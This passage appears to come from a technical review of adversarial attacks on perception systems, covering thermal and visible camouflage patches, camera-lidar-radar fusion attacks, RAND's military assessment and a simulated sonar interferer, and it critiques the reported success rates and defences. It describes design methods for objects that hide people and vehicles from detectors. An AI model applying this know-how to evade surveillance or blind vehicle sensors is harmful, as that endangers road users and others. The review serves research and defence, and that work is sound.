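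The researchers also replaced the optimised outlines with plain shapes of the same size in the same places. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study, reports joint success rates for each shape, ranging from 0% for a rectangle to 15% for a circle. The plain shapes covered as much of the person as the optimised ones, so coverage alone cannot explain the 73.33%.

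The extended study also let the search move the patch, which raised the joint success rate against YOLOv3 to 83.33%. Against five other detectors, the rate ranged from 67.50% to 80.00%. With 120 images, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the differences between these detectors are not meaningful.

For the physical trial, a person wore the patch while both cameras recorded about 200 video frames in each setting.

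| Setting | Success against YOLOv3 |
|---|---|
| Indoors, standing, facing the cameras at 4 metres | 73.5% |
| Turned by 15° | 67.0% |
| Turned by 30° | 46.5% |
| At 6 metres | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

The frames in each setting come from a single 20-second recording, so they are far from independent, and the results could change with another person or room. The researchers also set the detection threshold at 0.7, so a person detected with a confidence of 0.65 counted as missed. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the attack would have failed in that case.

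Wei and colleagues later included simulated side views in the search, which improved the attack's success rate at angled views by about 30% on average. In a similar trial on a vehicle, the success rate fell from 96.5% at 1 metre to 83.5% at 5 metres.

### A separate layer for each camera

Hu and Shi considered a plain white patch too weak against visible detectors, so they put a printed colour pattern for the visible camera in front of a cooling material for the thermal camera. They first searched for the eight-sided outline that most reduced the thermal detector's confidence, then kept that outline and searched for the colours that most reduced the visible detector's confidence. Both searches again used only confidence scores.

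On LLVIP with YOLOv3, the two-layer patch fooled both detectors in 98.17% of cases, after an average of 43 queries. In the same test, the shape-based attack by Wei and colleagues reached 89.73% and needed 198 queries. The two-layer patch did much worse against DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a joint success rate of 50.00%.

The colour pattern contributed little to the digital result. A single-colour patch still achieved 90.00%. Hu and Shi report no result for an unoptimised patch of the same size, so covering part of the target may account for some of the success.

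The physical patch was tested from five angles between −30° and 30°. It fooled the thermal detector every time. It fooled the visible detector 87.5% of the time overall, but only half the time at −30°. If each thermal image had a visible counterpart, the patch fooled both detectors in 87.5% of the pairs.

Covering a thermal pattern with a poster doesn't always work. Hu and Shi describe a 2022 design by Kim, Lee and Ro that placed a printed poster over metals and sandpaper with different emissivities, and note that the poster made the thermal pattern less distinct. This is expected because even a thin covering can hide much of the emissivity contrast beneath it. By contrast, a cold material behind a thin poster lowers the temperature of the poster's front.

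The two-layer patch did far worse when Long and colleagues tested it. On DroneVehicle with YOLOv5, it scored 28.2% and the shape-based patch scored 41.6%, the reverse of the order that Hu and Shi found. AdvPatch, which does not target the thermal camera, beat the two-layer patch in all 16 combinations of detector and dataset. AdvPatch's lead is less surprising if the rates are averages over the two bands, because strong success in the visible band can then offset failure in the thermal band.

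The comparison may also have disadvantaged the older attacks. Long and colleagues object that shape-based methods optimise a patch on a single pair of images and that the result doesn't suit other vehicles. The original studies searched again for each target, so reusing one outline on every vehicle would be a much harder test. A success rate from one of these papers is weak evidence of how the patch would perform in another paper's tests.

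### Colours that warm differently in the sun

CDUPatch needs no separate thermal layer because sunlight warms its printed colours by different amounts. Long and colleagues use a white-box attack that adjusts these colours with gradients from both the visible and infrared detectors, passing the infrared gradient back through a network that predicts the colours' infrared brightness.

On DroneVehicle, CDUPatch's success rate ranged from 57.5% with YOLOv8 to 70.4% with YOLOv3. Unlike attacks that search again for each target, CDUPatch uses one pattern for many vehicles, which is more realistic for a printed object.

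The physical evidence is harder to judge. Long and colleagues put printed boards on car roofs and filmed the cars from drones. They report that the patches worked from every side and at distances from 10 to 100 metres, but they show only example images and don't give success rates for each condition.

They also label one comparison with plain colours as real-world, and report that CDUPatch succeeded 71.5% of the time on visible images and 75.6% on infrared. Both numbers also appear in the digital results for YOLOv5 on MSDrone, where 71.5% is the main reported rate and 75.6% is the rate at a detection threshold of 0.7. So it is unclear whether this comparison, which is also the source of the plain-colour rates above, measured physical patches.

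### Materials with different emissivities

MEC-Patch, by Huang and colleagues, is designed to work without sunlight by combining materials that radiate heat to different degrees. Its circular or oval surface is divided into cells like a dartboard. An evolutionary search chooses the patch's position and outline and assigns one of 26 industrial materials to each cell. The search uses the detectors' outputs but not their gradients. All the tests are simulated.

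On DroneVehicle with YOLOv5, MEC-Patch scored 77.7%, compared with 66.7% for CDUPatch, 41.6% for the shape-based patch and 8.8% for a random patch. The rates for the older patches exactly match those published by Long and colleagues, so Huang and colleagues apparently reused those figures instead of running the older attacks on their own copies of the detectors. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences between the two papers' tests.

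They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the effect with YOLOv5.

| Version of MEC-Patch | Visible success | Thermal success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.2% | 76.8% |
| Without material modelling | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| Without the search over positions | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| Without the search over outlines | 45.8% | 42.1% |

Huang and colleagues treat the fall from 76.8% to 17.4% as proof that an attack must model real materials. However, removing the search over positions caused almost as large a drop in the thermal band and a slightly larger one in the visible band. The test also appears to use the same emissivity formula to design the patches and to generate the thermal images they are tested on. A patch designed without that formula would be at a disadvantage even if the formula described real thermal images poorly.

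The formula leaves out reflected radiation, so the simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes can't show whether a real patch would keep working as its surroundings change. In those scenes, MEC-Patch averaged 56.6% across five detectors, compared with 18.5% for the shape-based patch and about 1% for a random one.

The paper's list of materials also casts doubt on one of its main examples, aluminium that looks dark but radiates little heat. The list gives an emissivity of 0.25 for natural, red, green and gold anodised aluminium, but 0.55 and 0.82 for the black versions.

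### Success in each band and in both

A patch's success rates in each band don't determine how often it fools both detectors at once. A patch that fails on 30.8% of targets in the visible band and 26.2% in the thermal band could fool both detectors on anywhere from 43.0% of targets, if the failures never overlap, to 69.2%, if they overlap as much as possible. The last column of the table gives this range for studies that do not report a joint rate.

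| Patch | Test | Visible | Thermal | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, Wei and colleagues | Digital, YOLOv3 | – | – | 73.33% |
| Two layers, Hu and Shi | Digital, YOLOv3 | – | – | 98.17% |
| Two layers, Hu and Shi | Physical, YOLOv3 | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5%, if images are paired |
| Colour, Long and colleagues | Digital, YOLOv5 | 69.2% | 73.8% | 43.0% to 69.2% |
| Material, Huang and colleagues | Simulated, YOLOv5 | 64.2% | 76.8% | 41.0% to 64.2% |

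The headline rate of 77.7% for MEC-Patch is higher than its rate in either single band, so it can't be the share of vehicles that escaped detection in both bands unless the rates come from different images.

### Transfer between detectors

The transfer shown for CDUPatch and MEC-Patch is between detectors that use the same pair of cameras. Long and colleagues computed CDUPatch patches on one of four detectors and tested them against the other three. The success rate averaged 50.5%, compared with 64.5% against the detectors used to compute the patches. For MEC-Patch, which was tested with five detectors, the corresponding averages are 53.9% and 73.9%.

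YOLOv11, the newest detector in the MEC-Patch tests, was the hardest to mislead with patches computed on other detectors, which had success rates of 36.3% to 40.6%. Patches computed on YOLOv11 transferred best, with an average success rate of 58.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute the transfer to physical properties that don't depend on a particular network. That explanation isn't needed, because CDUPatch, which uses gradients, kept a slightly larger share of its success when transferred.

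In all these tests, the attacker designed the patch for both bands. The results show that a patch can still work when the detector changes, but they don't show whether a pattern designed only for visible cameras also works on a thermal detector.

### Fixed patterns for thermal cameras

Studies of thermal cameras alone show how well one pattern generalises when it is designed for that sensor. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu and colleagues computed a single arrangement of cold, curved strips and applied it to every pedestrian. Against YOLOv3, it succeeded on 62.42% of pedestrians in the original dataset and 34.27% to 77.01% in four others. When a person wore the pattern, it succeeded in 92.59% of images overall, with 100% success at distances up to 6 metres and 85.29% at 8.4 metres.

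The attack did not depend heavily on the exact pattern. Choosing the best of a set of random patterns gave 55.41%, 7 points less than the full search, and making the strips look warm instead of cold still gave 51.59%. Breaking up the body's outline in a thermal image may be enough to produce much of the effect.

Hu and colleagues seem to have measured transfer between detectors only on images where the pattern had already fooled its source detector. This probably explains why a pattern computed on DETR succeeded on only 20.20% of pedestrians against DETR itself but on 90.00% against another detector, Mask R-CNN. The 20.20% rate fits 20 successes in 99 images, while the DETR pattern's transfer rates of 90%, 85% and 80% fit 18, 17 and 16 successes in 20.

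The pattern computed on YOLOv3 has a transfer rate of 60.20% against Faster R-CNN and 14.30% against DETR. If these rates cover only images on which the pattern had already fooled YOLOv3, then it fooled both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on about 38% of all images, and both YOLOv3 and DETR on about 9%. Its overall success rate against Faster R-CNN or DETR would be higher if it also fooled that detector on images where it had failed against YOLOv3.

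Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attacked CLIP models adapted to infrared images and vision-language models that generate text about such images. They call the effect cross-modal because changing an image alters the text, but the only sensor involved is a thermal camera. With the patch applied, one CLIP model misclassified 94.33% of images of people. The patch transferred far better to other datasets than to other models, with success rates of 93.36% to 100% on four other datasets using the same model, but only 13.95% to 51.15% on three other CLIP models.

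In the physical trial, the patch succeeded in 70.76% of indoor frames and 73.96% of outdoor frames. Hu and colleagues suggest that complex outdoor backgrounds helped the attack. Such backgrounds could also cause errors when nobody is wearing a patch, and the published averages include no unpatched baseline for comparison.

In these trials, the wearer's outer garment covered the patch. The thermal camera still recorded the cold pattern, but a visible camera would record only the garment. A physical pattern can therefore be effective in one band without being recorded at all in the other.

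### Defences

Training a detector on patched images reduced attack success in all three studies that tried it. Joint success fell from 73.33% to 50.00% for the shape-based patch and from 98.17% to 68.31% for the two-layer patch. For the thermal pattern by Hu and colleagues, success fell from 86.21% to 28.16%, then rose to 36.89% when they recomputed the pattern against the retrained detector.

Filling in the patched area with plausible image content reduced the two-layer patch's joint success rate to 33.72% but left the thermal pattern's success rate at 66.09%, even though the defender knew where the patch was. The two-layer test was easier for the defender because Hu and Shi counted the defence as successful if either detector found the target.

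### What a transfer trial would need

All the patches reported to work on both cameras were designed jointly for both, using thermal detectors and a model of the patch's thermal appearance from the start. A transfer trial would have to keep thermal data out of the design. Researchers would compute a pattern using only visible images and a visible detector, fix the ink and backing material in advance, and then record the object with both cameras.

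A good first trial would use sun-warmed boards like those used for CDUPatch. The thermal camera can record their colours as temperature differences, so the trial could focus on whether the resulting pattern misleads the thermal detector. The researchers should measure the thermal contrast before running the detector, because they can learn little about the model from a failed attack if the pattern is barely distinguishable from noise. They should also repeat the trial under cloud and at night, when the contrast may disappear.

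The comparison needs at least two controls, a blank board and a board with the same colours rearranged at random. The rearranged board covers the same area as the optimised one and absorbs about as much sunlight. If it hides just as many vehicles from the thermal detector, the optimised pattern has not transferred, even if the detector often fails.

The trial should report a separate success rate for each band and calculate the joint rate from images that both cameras took at the same moment. It should count separate scenes, not neighbouring video frames. It would need about 200 independent scenes for each pattern to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a thermal success rate of 20% from a control rate of 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer might be enough if the researchers tested every pattern on the same vehicles under the same conditions.

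## Tests on systems that combine sensors

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND argue that combining several sensors would probably defeat adversarial attacks on military systems, because each attack is limited to one modality. For example, a patch printed to fool a camera would not fool a radar.

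The example is sound, because ordinary ink barely changes a radar echo. But the conclusion also requires that an attacker can't design one object to fool several sensors, and can't mislead the whole system through a single sensor.

### The RAND assessment

Zhang and colleagues imagined a military system that searches for one valuable vehicle using aerial cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted voice communications. They tested attacks on each source separately.

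In the first test, a digital attack reduced a small image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker had access to the classifier itself, and to 18% when the attacker had only a surrogate with a different design and different training images. Blurring the surrogate's training images to imitate a different camera hardly weakened the attack, which reduced accuracy to 20%.

Physical patches did much worse. The researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone at altitudes of up to 400 feet, using patches computed with full access to three detectors. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. On the real vehicle, they disrupted detection at about 100 feet, where detectors drew boxes around two separate objects instead of one Jeep. Above roughly that altitude, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, even though the researchers had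 designed them for that type of sensor.

The 100-foot limit applies only to this camera and these patches. Zhang and colleagues don't give success rates by altitude, and one of their detectors often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. They estimate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least the size of a football field.

The radar test used simulated corner reflectors, which send radar waves strongly back towards their source. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100% for how well a detector locates and labels objects, fell from 57% to 32% when the reflectors were placed on the vehicles. It stayed at 57% when they were scattered elsewhere in the scene, so the drop came from bright spots on the vehicles rather than clutter in general. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored the score to 56%.

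The retraining result is encouraging, but it covers only a small reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger reflectors, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely. Using a reflector is also more like dazzling the radar than adding an adversarial perturbation, since the reflector's shape does not depend on the detector's parameters.

The voice test did involve transfer, but between tasks, not sensors. The researchers perturbed recordings to mislead a speech-to-text model, then gave them to a model that identifies speakers. The speaker model's average accuracy fell from 82% to 70%. Ordinary static did more damage, reducing accuracy to 56%, but the researchers didn't match its loudness to that of the perturbations.

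None of these experiments presented one object to two sensors, so they did not test the claim that several sensors would defeat an attack. To support that claim, Zhang and colleagues cite research on combining different models and an interview with an expert from DARPA, the US military research agency.

### Shared failures and voting rules

The RAND report also contains evidence against relying on a simple vote between sensors. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road at night. The vehicle had a camera, lidar and radar, and nobody had attacked any of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

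The tracking software was partly at fault because it discarded its record of an object's movement whenever the object's classification changed, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. The official investigation reported that Uber's later software, which keeps this record, would have prevented the collision. The crash is therefore limited evidence about sensors, but it shows that one unusual object can cause trouble for several sensors at once.

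A calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each of three sensors misses a real vehicle in 10% of frames and reports a non-existent one in 5%, and that these errors are independent. An attacker then makes one sensor miss the vehicle in every frame.

| The system reports a vehicle if | Misses, no attack | Misses, one sensor attacked | False reports, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects one | 0.1% | 1% | 14.3% |
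| At least two sensors detect one | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% |
| All three sensors detect one | 27.1% | 100% | 0.01% |

The first rule tolerates the attack well but produces many false reports. The second is a common compromise, but attacking one sensor makes misses nearly seven times as frequent. All of these figures assume that the sensors miss the vehicle independently of one another. If they always missed it in the same frames, every rule would miss it 10% of the time without an attack.

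### Attacks through the camera alone

A vote requires a separate detector for each sensor, an arrangement called decision-level fusion. Many systems instead use feature-level fusion, in which one network merges features from all the sensors before it detects anything. In cascaded fusion, one sensor proposes regions of interest and the others examine only those regions.

In the last two designs, an attacker may not need to mislead every sensor. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD, a feature-level detector that combines a camera image with lidar data. They had full access to the model and digitally changed only the image. The attack hid 94.17% of 10,920 vehicles and 97.11% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists, although the lidar data still contained all of them. A single patch applied to many different vehicles hid 64.03% of them, while patches of random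 noise in the same places hid none.

AVOD did use its lidar data. When Park and colleagues paired images with lidar data from different scenes, the model still correctly located 91% of the objects in the lidar data. It mostly followed the lidar when unperturbed inputs disagreed, but a perturbed image could override the lidar.

A toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose a detector reports a vehicle when its score exceeds 5. The lidar contributes 9 when a vehicle is present, and ordinary images contribute between −1 and 1. Swapping one ordinary image for another never changes the result. But if a perturbed image contributes −10, the score falls to −1 and the detector misses the vehicle. A sensor's usual influence is therefore a poor predictor of its influence under attack. A voting system is safer in this respect because the camera's contribution can't exceed one vote.

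Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, used a simulated object instead of editing pixels freely. They placed one textured shape on the roofs of many vehicles and calculated how it would appear to the camera and the lidar. They made some versions of the object using gradients from only one input, but every version appeared in both.

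The table gives the share of attacks that hid the vehicle or created at least one false detection. A vehicle counted as hidden if no predicted box overlapped it by more than 70%, so the detector may have drawn a badly placed box around some of these vehicles. KITTI is a public driving dataset, and Xenith is the researchers' own.

| Detector | Gradients used to design the object | KITTI | Xenith |
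|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.23% | 32.60% |
| Camera and lidar | None (random object) | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 28.43% | 49.59% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.68% | 49.76% |

Adding a camera protected the system well against objects designed through the lidar, but it also let the attacker attack through the camera. On Xenith, the best attack on the combined system succeeded more often than the attack on the lidar-only detector, and on KITTI the two succeeded about equally often. On Xenith, using the camera's gradients alone was almost as effective as using both sensors' gradients.

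These attacks don't require transfer between sensors. The attacker has the combined model and can calculate how a change in the camera's input affects the model's final output. A pattern could therefore defeat the combined system without affecting a separate lidar detector.

### Camera and radar

Damaging the camera's input can have a similar effect on systems that combine cameras with radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on nuScenes, another driving dataset. They blurred or distorted the images in eight ways and separately corrupted the radar data in three. They did not optimise any of these changes against a model, so their results measure sensitivity to damaged data more than resistance to deliberate attacks.

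The table shows the change in mean average precision for CRN and RADIANT, which detect objects, and the change in average error for Cam&mmWave and DORN, which estimate distances. All changes are relative because the clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests. For example, CRN's clean score is 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other.

| Model and measure | Strong vertical motion blur | 70% of radar points removed | 200% error in radar distances |
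|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, precision | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RADIANT, precision | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN, distance error | +333% | +2% | +17% |

The 25% losses may understate the damage to detection, because Zhou and colleagues altered images from only the front camera, one of six on nuScenes vehicles. At the strongest settings, seven of the eight distortions reduced RADIANT's precision to between 0.270 and 0.272. If the score covers all six cameras, these nearly identical values could mean that the model detected almost nothing in front of the vehicle and that the remaining score came from the other views.

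Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how these models use radar. Radar data are sparse, so the detectors typically use the camera to propose objects and keep only the radar points that match. This filters out many false radar points, but it also discards correct ones when the camera has missed an object, which is when a second sensor would be most useful. Correct radar data may therefore do little to protect a model that is robust to bad radar data.

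### Objects designed for several sensors

In 2021, before the RAND report appeared, Cao and colleagues published an attack that uses one three-dimensional shape against both a camera and a lidar. The shape was designed for both sensors together, so this is not transfer, but it already contradicted the claim that attacks were limited to one modality.

*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for Cao and colleagues' attack of 18.6% against a camera detector, 44.2% against a combined camera-lidar detector, and 20.9% against both at once. These figures can't be right as they stand, because an attack can't mislead both detectors more often than it misleads the camera detector.

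Their own experiment is more useful because it separates transfer from joint design. A language model repeatedly edited the written description of a pedestrian-like figure, and other software turned each description into a 3D object. The researchers digitally inserted these objects into 50 moments from nuScenes scenes and viewed each from four sides. The attack used only the detectors' outputs and made up to 800 queries per object.

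| Detector outputs used to design the figure | Camera detector misses it | Camera-lidar detector misses it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary figure) | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| None (random edits) | 14.1% | 35.0% | 13.9% |
| Camera detector only | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Camera-lidar detector only | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

The combined detector missed a figure designed against the camera detector only 23.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for an ordinary figure. Random edits were more effective than this design. This supports the first half of the RAND argument, that attacks designed for one sensor transfer poorly. However, designing against both detectors raised the joint success rate to 64.0%.

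This result differs from Tu and colleagues' because their camera-based attack used gradients from the combined system, while the camera-only version here used a separate camera detector. Keeping the combined model secret might therefore protect it from an attacker who can't query it, but not from one who can obtain a similar model. The joint design still succeeded 66.2% of the time after Li and colleagues replaced the camera-lidar detector with another, and 53.7% after they replaced the camera detector.

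Nobody has built these figures, and the simulation may favour the attack. The combined detector missed an ordinary figure four times as often as the camera detector did, which suggests that the simulated lidar data did not look much like a real pedestrian. The attack also hides only the inserted figure, not a real person or vehicle nearby.

### A physical trial with camera, lidar and radar

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) ran a physical trial with all three sensors. They placed two small composite objects near a parked car and drove a test vehicle towards it. The objects' colour pattern misled the camera, their position mainly affected the lidar detector, and the way they reflected radio waves weakened the parked car's radar echo.

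The trial used decision-level fusion and counted the car as detected if any one sensor reported it, which is the hardest rule for an attacker. The next table shows the share of frames in which each part of the system detected the car.

| Sensor | Without the objects (343 frames) | With the objects (351 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| Any of the three | – | 10% |

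The attack therefore succeeded in 90% of frames. The frames come from repeated drives in only two places, so they are far from independent. Even so, a drop this large on real sensors is strong evidence that a physical attack can succeed against a system that combines a camera, lidar and radar.

Zhu and colleagues had full access to the system and designed the objects for all three sensors, so their result isn't evidence of transfer. The colour pattern alone had no effect on lidar or radar. The radar part of the attack did not mislead a trained model, because the system used a conventional detector that ignores echoes below a threshold. The camera and lidar models, YOLOv3 and PointPillars, date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones might respond differently.

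In simulations on KITTI scenes, the full method succeeded in 94% of cases, but choosing the objects' positions at random reduced this to 1%. The attack therefore depended on where the objects were placed near the car.

In the same simulations, an older rooftop object designed to fool camera and lidar never succeeded against the three-sensor system under the any-sensor rule, because the radar detected the vehicle every time. The camera detected it in only 1% of cases and the lidar in 51%. Under a majority vote, the vehicle would have gone undetected in 48% to 49% of cases, because at least one other sensor would have had to detect it along with the radar.

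Occasional detections may also be less useful than they seem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even an attack with 99% success would leave a vehicle detectable once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second, enough for a good algorithm to track it. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. A surveillance system can collect such detections over several minutes, but an approaching car has only seconds to do so.

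Driving software also often ignores isolated detections to avoid braking for false alarms. If a tracker needs three detections within ten frames, and each frame has an independent 1% chance of producing one, only about 0.01% of ten-frame windows will contain enough detections. In the physical trial, the system never detected the parked car at 15 to 30 metres, and detected it in 24% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. When Zhu and colleagues fed the results into Baidu's Apollo driving software, Apollo's planned path led to a collision in both places. Without the objects, Apollo stopped 8 metres short.

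### Retraining and consistency checks

Park and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, to reduce the success rate of their image attack from 94% to 63%. A fusion layer designed to tolerate one corrupted sensor, together with a matching training method, reduced it only to 80%. This defence was better at preventing false vehicles, cutting that attack's success rate from 89% to 39%. Both defences made the detector less accurate on clean data.

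Tu and colleagues got much better results with adversarial training, which reduced their attack's success rate on Xenith from 49.76% to 14.97%. Adding layers that remove noise from the image features reduced it further, to 10.82%, close to the 9.17% that a random object achieved against the undefended detector. Average precision on clean data fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%.

But even the stronger defence left many false detections. The rate of hidden vehicles fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, while the rate of attacks that created false vehicles fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining false detections to a weakness in how the detector combines the sensors, which is by matching each lidar point to a pixel. Two objects far apart in space can be neighbours in the image, so a small matching error can attach features from the rooftop object to lidar points much further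 away. Such errors are hard to avoid because the lidar scans continuously while the camera captures a whole image at once.

Training a model against attacks on one sensor can make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, using camera-lidar detectors trained on data from Waymo's self-driving cars. A plausible reason is that the model learns to rely less on the attacked sensor and more on the other. For example, if a detector shifts from equal weights to 20% camera and 80% lidar, a camera attack has less effect, but the same error in the lidar data has 60% more effect than before.

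Adversarial training sometimes failed even on the sensor it was meant to protect. After training on images with perturbations across the whole frame, one detector's precision on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. That detector also became easier to mislead with perturbed images, except very strongly perturbed ones, which defeated every model. Training on attacks against both sensors avoided many of these problems but made the detectors only slightly more robust.

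The type of attack used in training may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues had better results when they confined the perturbations to the areas around cars. Tu and colleagues' rooftop object was similarly confined and appeared in both inputs. A model trained to withstand arbitrary changes to every pixel may lose useful information. But training on a narrower attack may not protect the model against other objects.

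Retraining was less effective against the three-sensor attack. Zhu and colleagues trained the system to be less sensitive to objects where their method tends to place them, which reduced the attack's success rate in simulation from 94% to 50%.

Another approach is to check whether the sensors agree. Zhou and colleagues propose dividing the difference between the camera's and the radar's distance estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If the camera gives 40 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and the radar gives 20 metres with an uncertainty of 1, the result is 20/3, or about 6.7, which would be a clear warning. They have not tested the idea as a defence.

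Such a warning doesn't identify which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's output with a prediction from earlier frames, which might reveal the one that changed suddenly. Neither check would help much against the attack on all three sensors. In most frames no sensor detected the parked car, so there was no disagreement to find, and the car had been hidden since the test vehicle was 30 metres away.

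### Which designs gain protection

Whether combining sensors helps against attacks depends partly on the single-sensor system it replaces. Wang and colleagues found that their combined detectors usually withstood image attacks better than a camera-only detector, and lidar attacks better than a lidar-only one. Tu and colleagues found that adding a camera to a lidar system could make it easier to attack. Both findings can be true because a second sensor supplies information that an attack on the first doesn't affect, but also gives the attacker another input to target.

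Zhu and colleagues estimated how much seven fusion systems rely on each sensor by changing one property of their objects at a time and recording how much the final confidence changed. The shares in the table add up to 1 for each system, and a dash means the system doesn't use that sensor.

| System | Type of fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Decision-level | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
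| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| RadarNet | Feature-level | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | Feature-level | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The shares are rough, because moving an object affects all three sensors and Zhu and colleagues attribute that effect to lidar. In general, though, the decision-level system relies on its sensors fairly evenly, while most of the others depend heavily on one, which isn't always the camera. RRPN, for example, uses radar to propose regions of the camera image, so an attacker who suppresses the radar detection leaves no region to examine.

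Decision-level fusion protects best against an attack designed for one sensor, provided that the system accepts a detection from any single sensor. The attack can stop one detector from detecting the object, but it can't give that detector more influence than the fusion rule allows. Feature-level fusion has no such built-in limit, so any protection depends on what the network has learned. Cascaded fusion protects least when the attack targets the first sensor. Even the any-sensor rule failed in 90% of frames when the object was designed to fool every sensor.

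That rule also makes false alarms easier to cause, since an attacker needs to fool only one sensor to make the car detect a vehicle that isn't there. The RAND experiments did not test such decoys, although a car that brakes sharply for nothing can also cause a crash. One compromise would be for the car to slow gently when one sensor detects a vehicle, and to make an emergency stop only when a second sensor detects it too.

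## Sound and vibration: simulated sonar attacks and signal injection

The systems above combine only electromagnetic sensors. Researchers have also attacked mechanical ones, such as microphones, sonar and motion sensors, but they either designed a sound to fool a sound classifier or injected a false signal into a sensor. No perturbation carried over from a camera or radar in either case.

### A simulated attack on sonar

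In Bassett and colleagues' submarine simulation, a neural network classifies recordings from an underwater microphone by whether a submarine is present. A second sound source, called the interferer, emits a sound designed to make the network misclassify the recordings.

The attacker can't edit the recording and controls only the interferer's sound. Write a for that sound and b for the submarine's, each as a list of values over time. Sounds in water add up, so the microphone receives

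s = Ha + Gb,

where the matrices H and G describe how the water carries each sound to the microphone. Bassett and colleagues calculate this effect from the wave equation. Software then turns s into a spectrogram, which the network classifies.

The attacker improves a by backpropagating the network's loss through the spectrogram calculation and the matrix H, as in the thermal-camera formula above. Each step also removes any frequencies that the interferer is not allowed to emit.

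The simulated sea is a flat square, 100 metres on a side, with no surface or seabed to produce echoes. The submarine is 78 metres from the microphone, and the interferer is directly between them, 8 metres from the submarine. All three stay still during each one-second recording. The interferer may use frequencies from 100 to 6,000 Hz, but the upper limit has no effect, because a simulation with 6,000 time steps per second can't represent frequencies above 3,000 Hz.

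The classification task is much simpler than classifying real sonar. Each source emits one pure tone between 10 and 800 Hz. A tone of 400 Hz or less counts as a submarine, and anything higher as harmless. Bassett and colleagues added random noise to every recording. They took three classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, retrained the final layers on 3,200 spectrograms, and tested the attack on 800 others.

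| Network | Accuracy without interferer | Accuracy with interferer |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% |

Many of the interfering sounds were much weaker than the submarine's. In one example, a sound with a tenth of the submarine's amplitude lowered Inception V3's confidence that a submarine was present from 99.0% to 0.01%. In another, a sound nearly 20 times weaker than the submarine's lowered GoogLeNet's confidence from 95.7% to 0.01%. The interferer can't have worked by cancelling the submarine's 70 Hz tone, because that tone was below the interferer's lower frequency limit.

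The near-perfect success rate depends on how much the attacker knew. Bassett and colleagues had full access to each network and computed a separate sound for each recording, based on the exact noise in it. A real interferer would have to emit its sound before knowing what noise the microphone would record. The researchers leave the design of sounds that work under any noise to future research. About half of the successes made the network report a submarine that wasn't there, which wouldn't help a submarine hide.

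The simulation only roughly approximates the water. Its grid points are about 1 metre apart, but an 800 Hz tone has a wavelength of only 1.9 metres in seawater. Such simulations usually need around ten points per wavelength, so this one probably distorts most of the simulated sounds. Bassett and colleagues call the grid fairly coarse and the experiments a proof of concept. They did not test the method at sea, where echoes and movement would also change H.

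They don't report a test of transfer between the three networks either, although it would have been easy. Because the water's effect is linear and the microphone doesn't move, they could calculate that effect once and reuse it, which made each evaluation about 67 to 137 times faster. They computed all 2,400 or so interfering sounds in a few hours, and could then have tested each one on the other two networks.

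The simulation shows that a sonar classifier can be vulnerable to sound even when the attacker can't edit its input directly. It provides no evidence that a perturbation made for a camera or radar would work on sonar. Bassett and colleagues suggest using the equations for electromagnetic waves to attack other receivers in the same way, but each signal would still be designed for its target receiver.

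### Image networks that process sound

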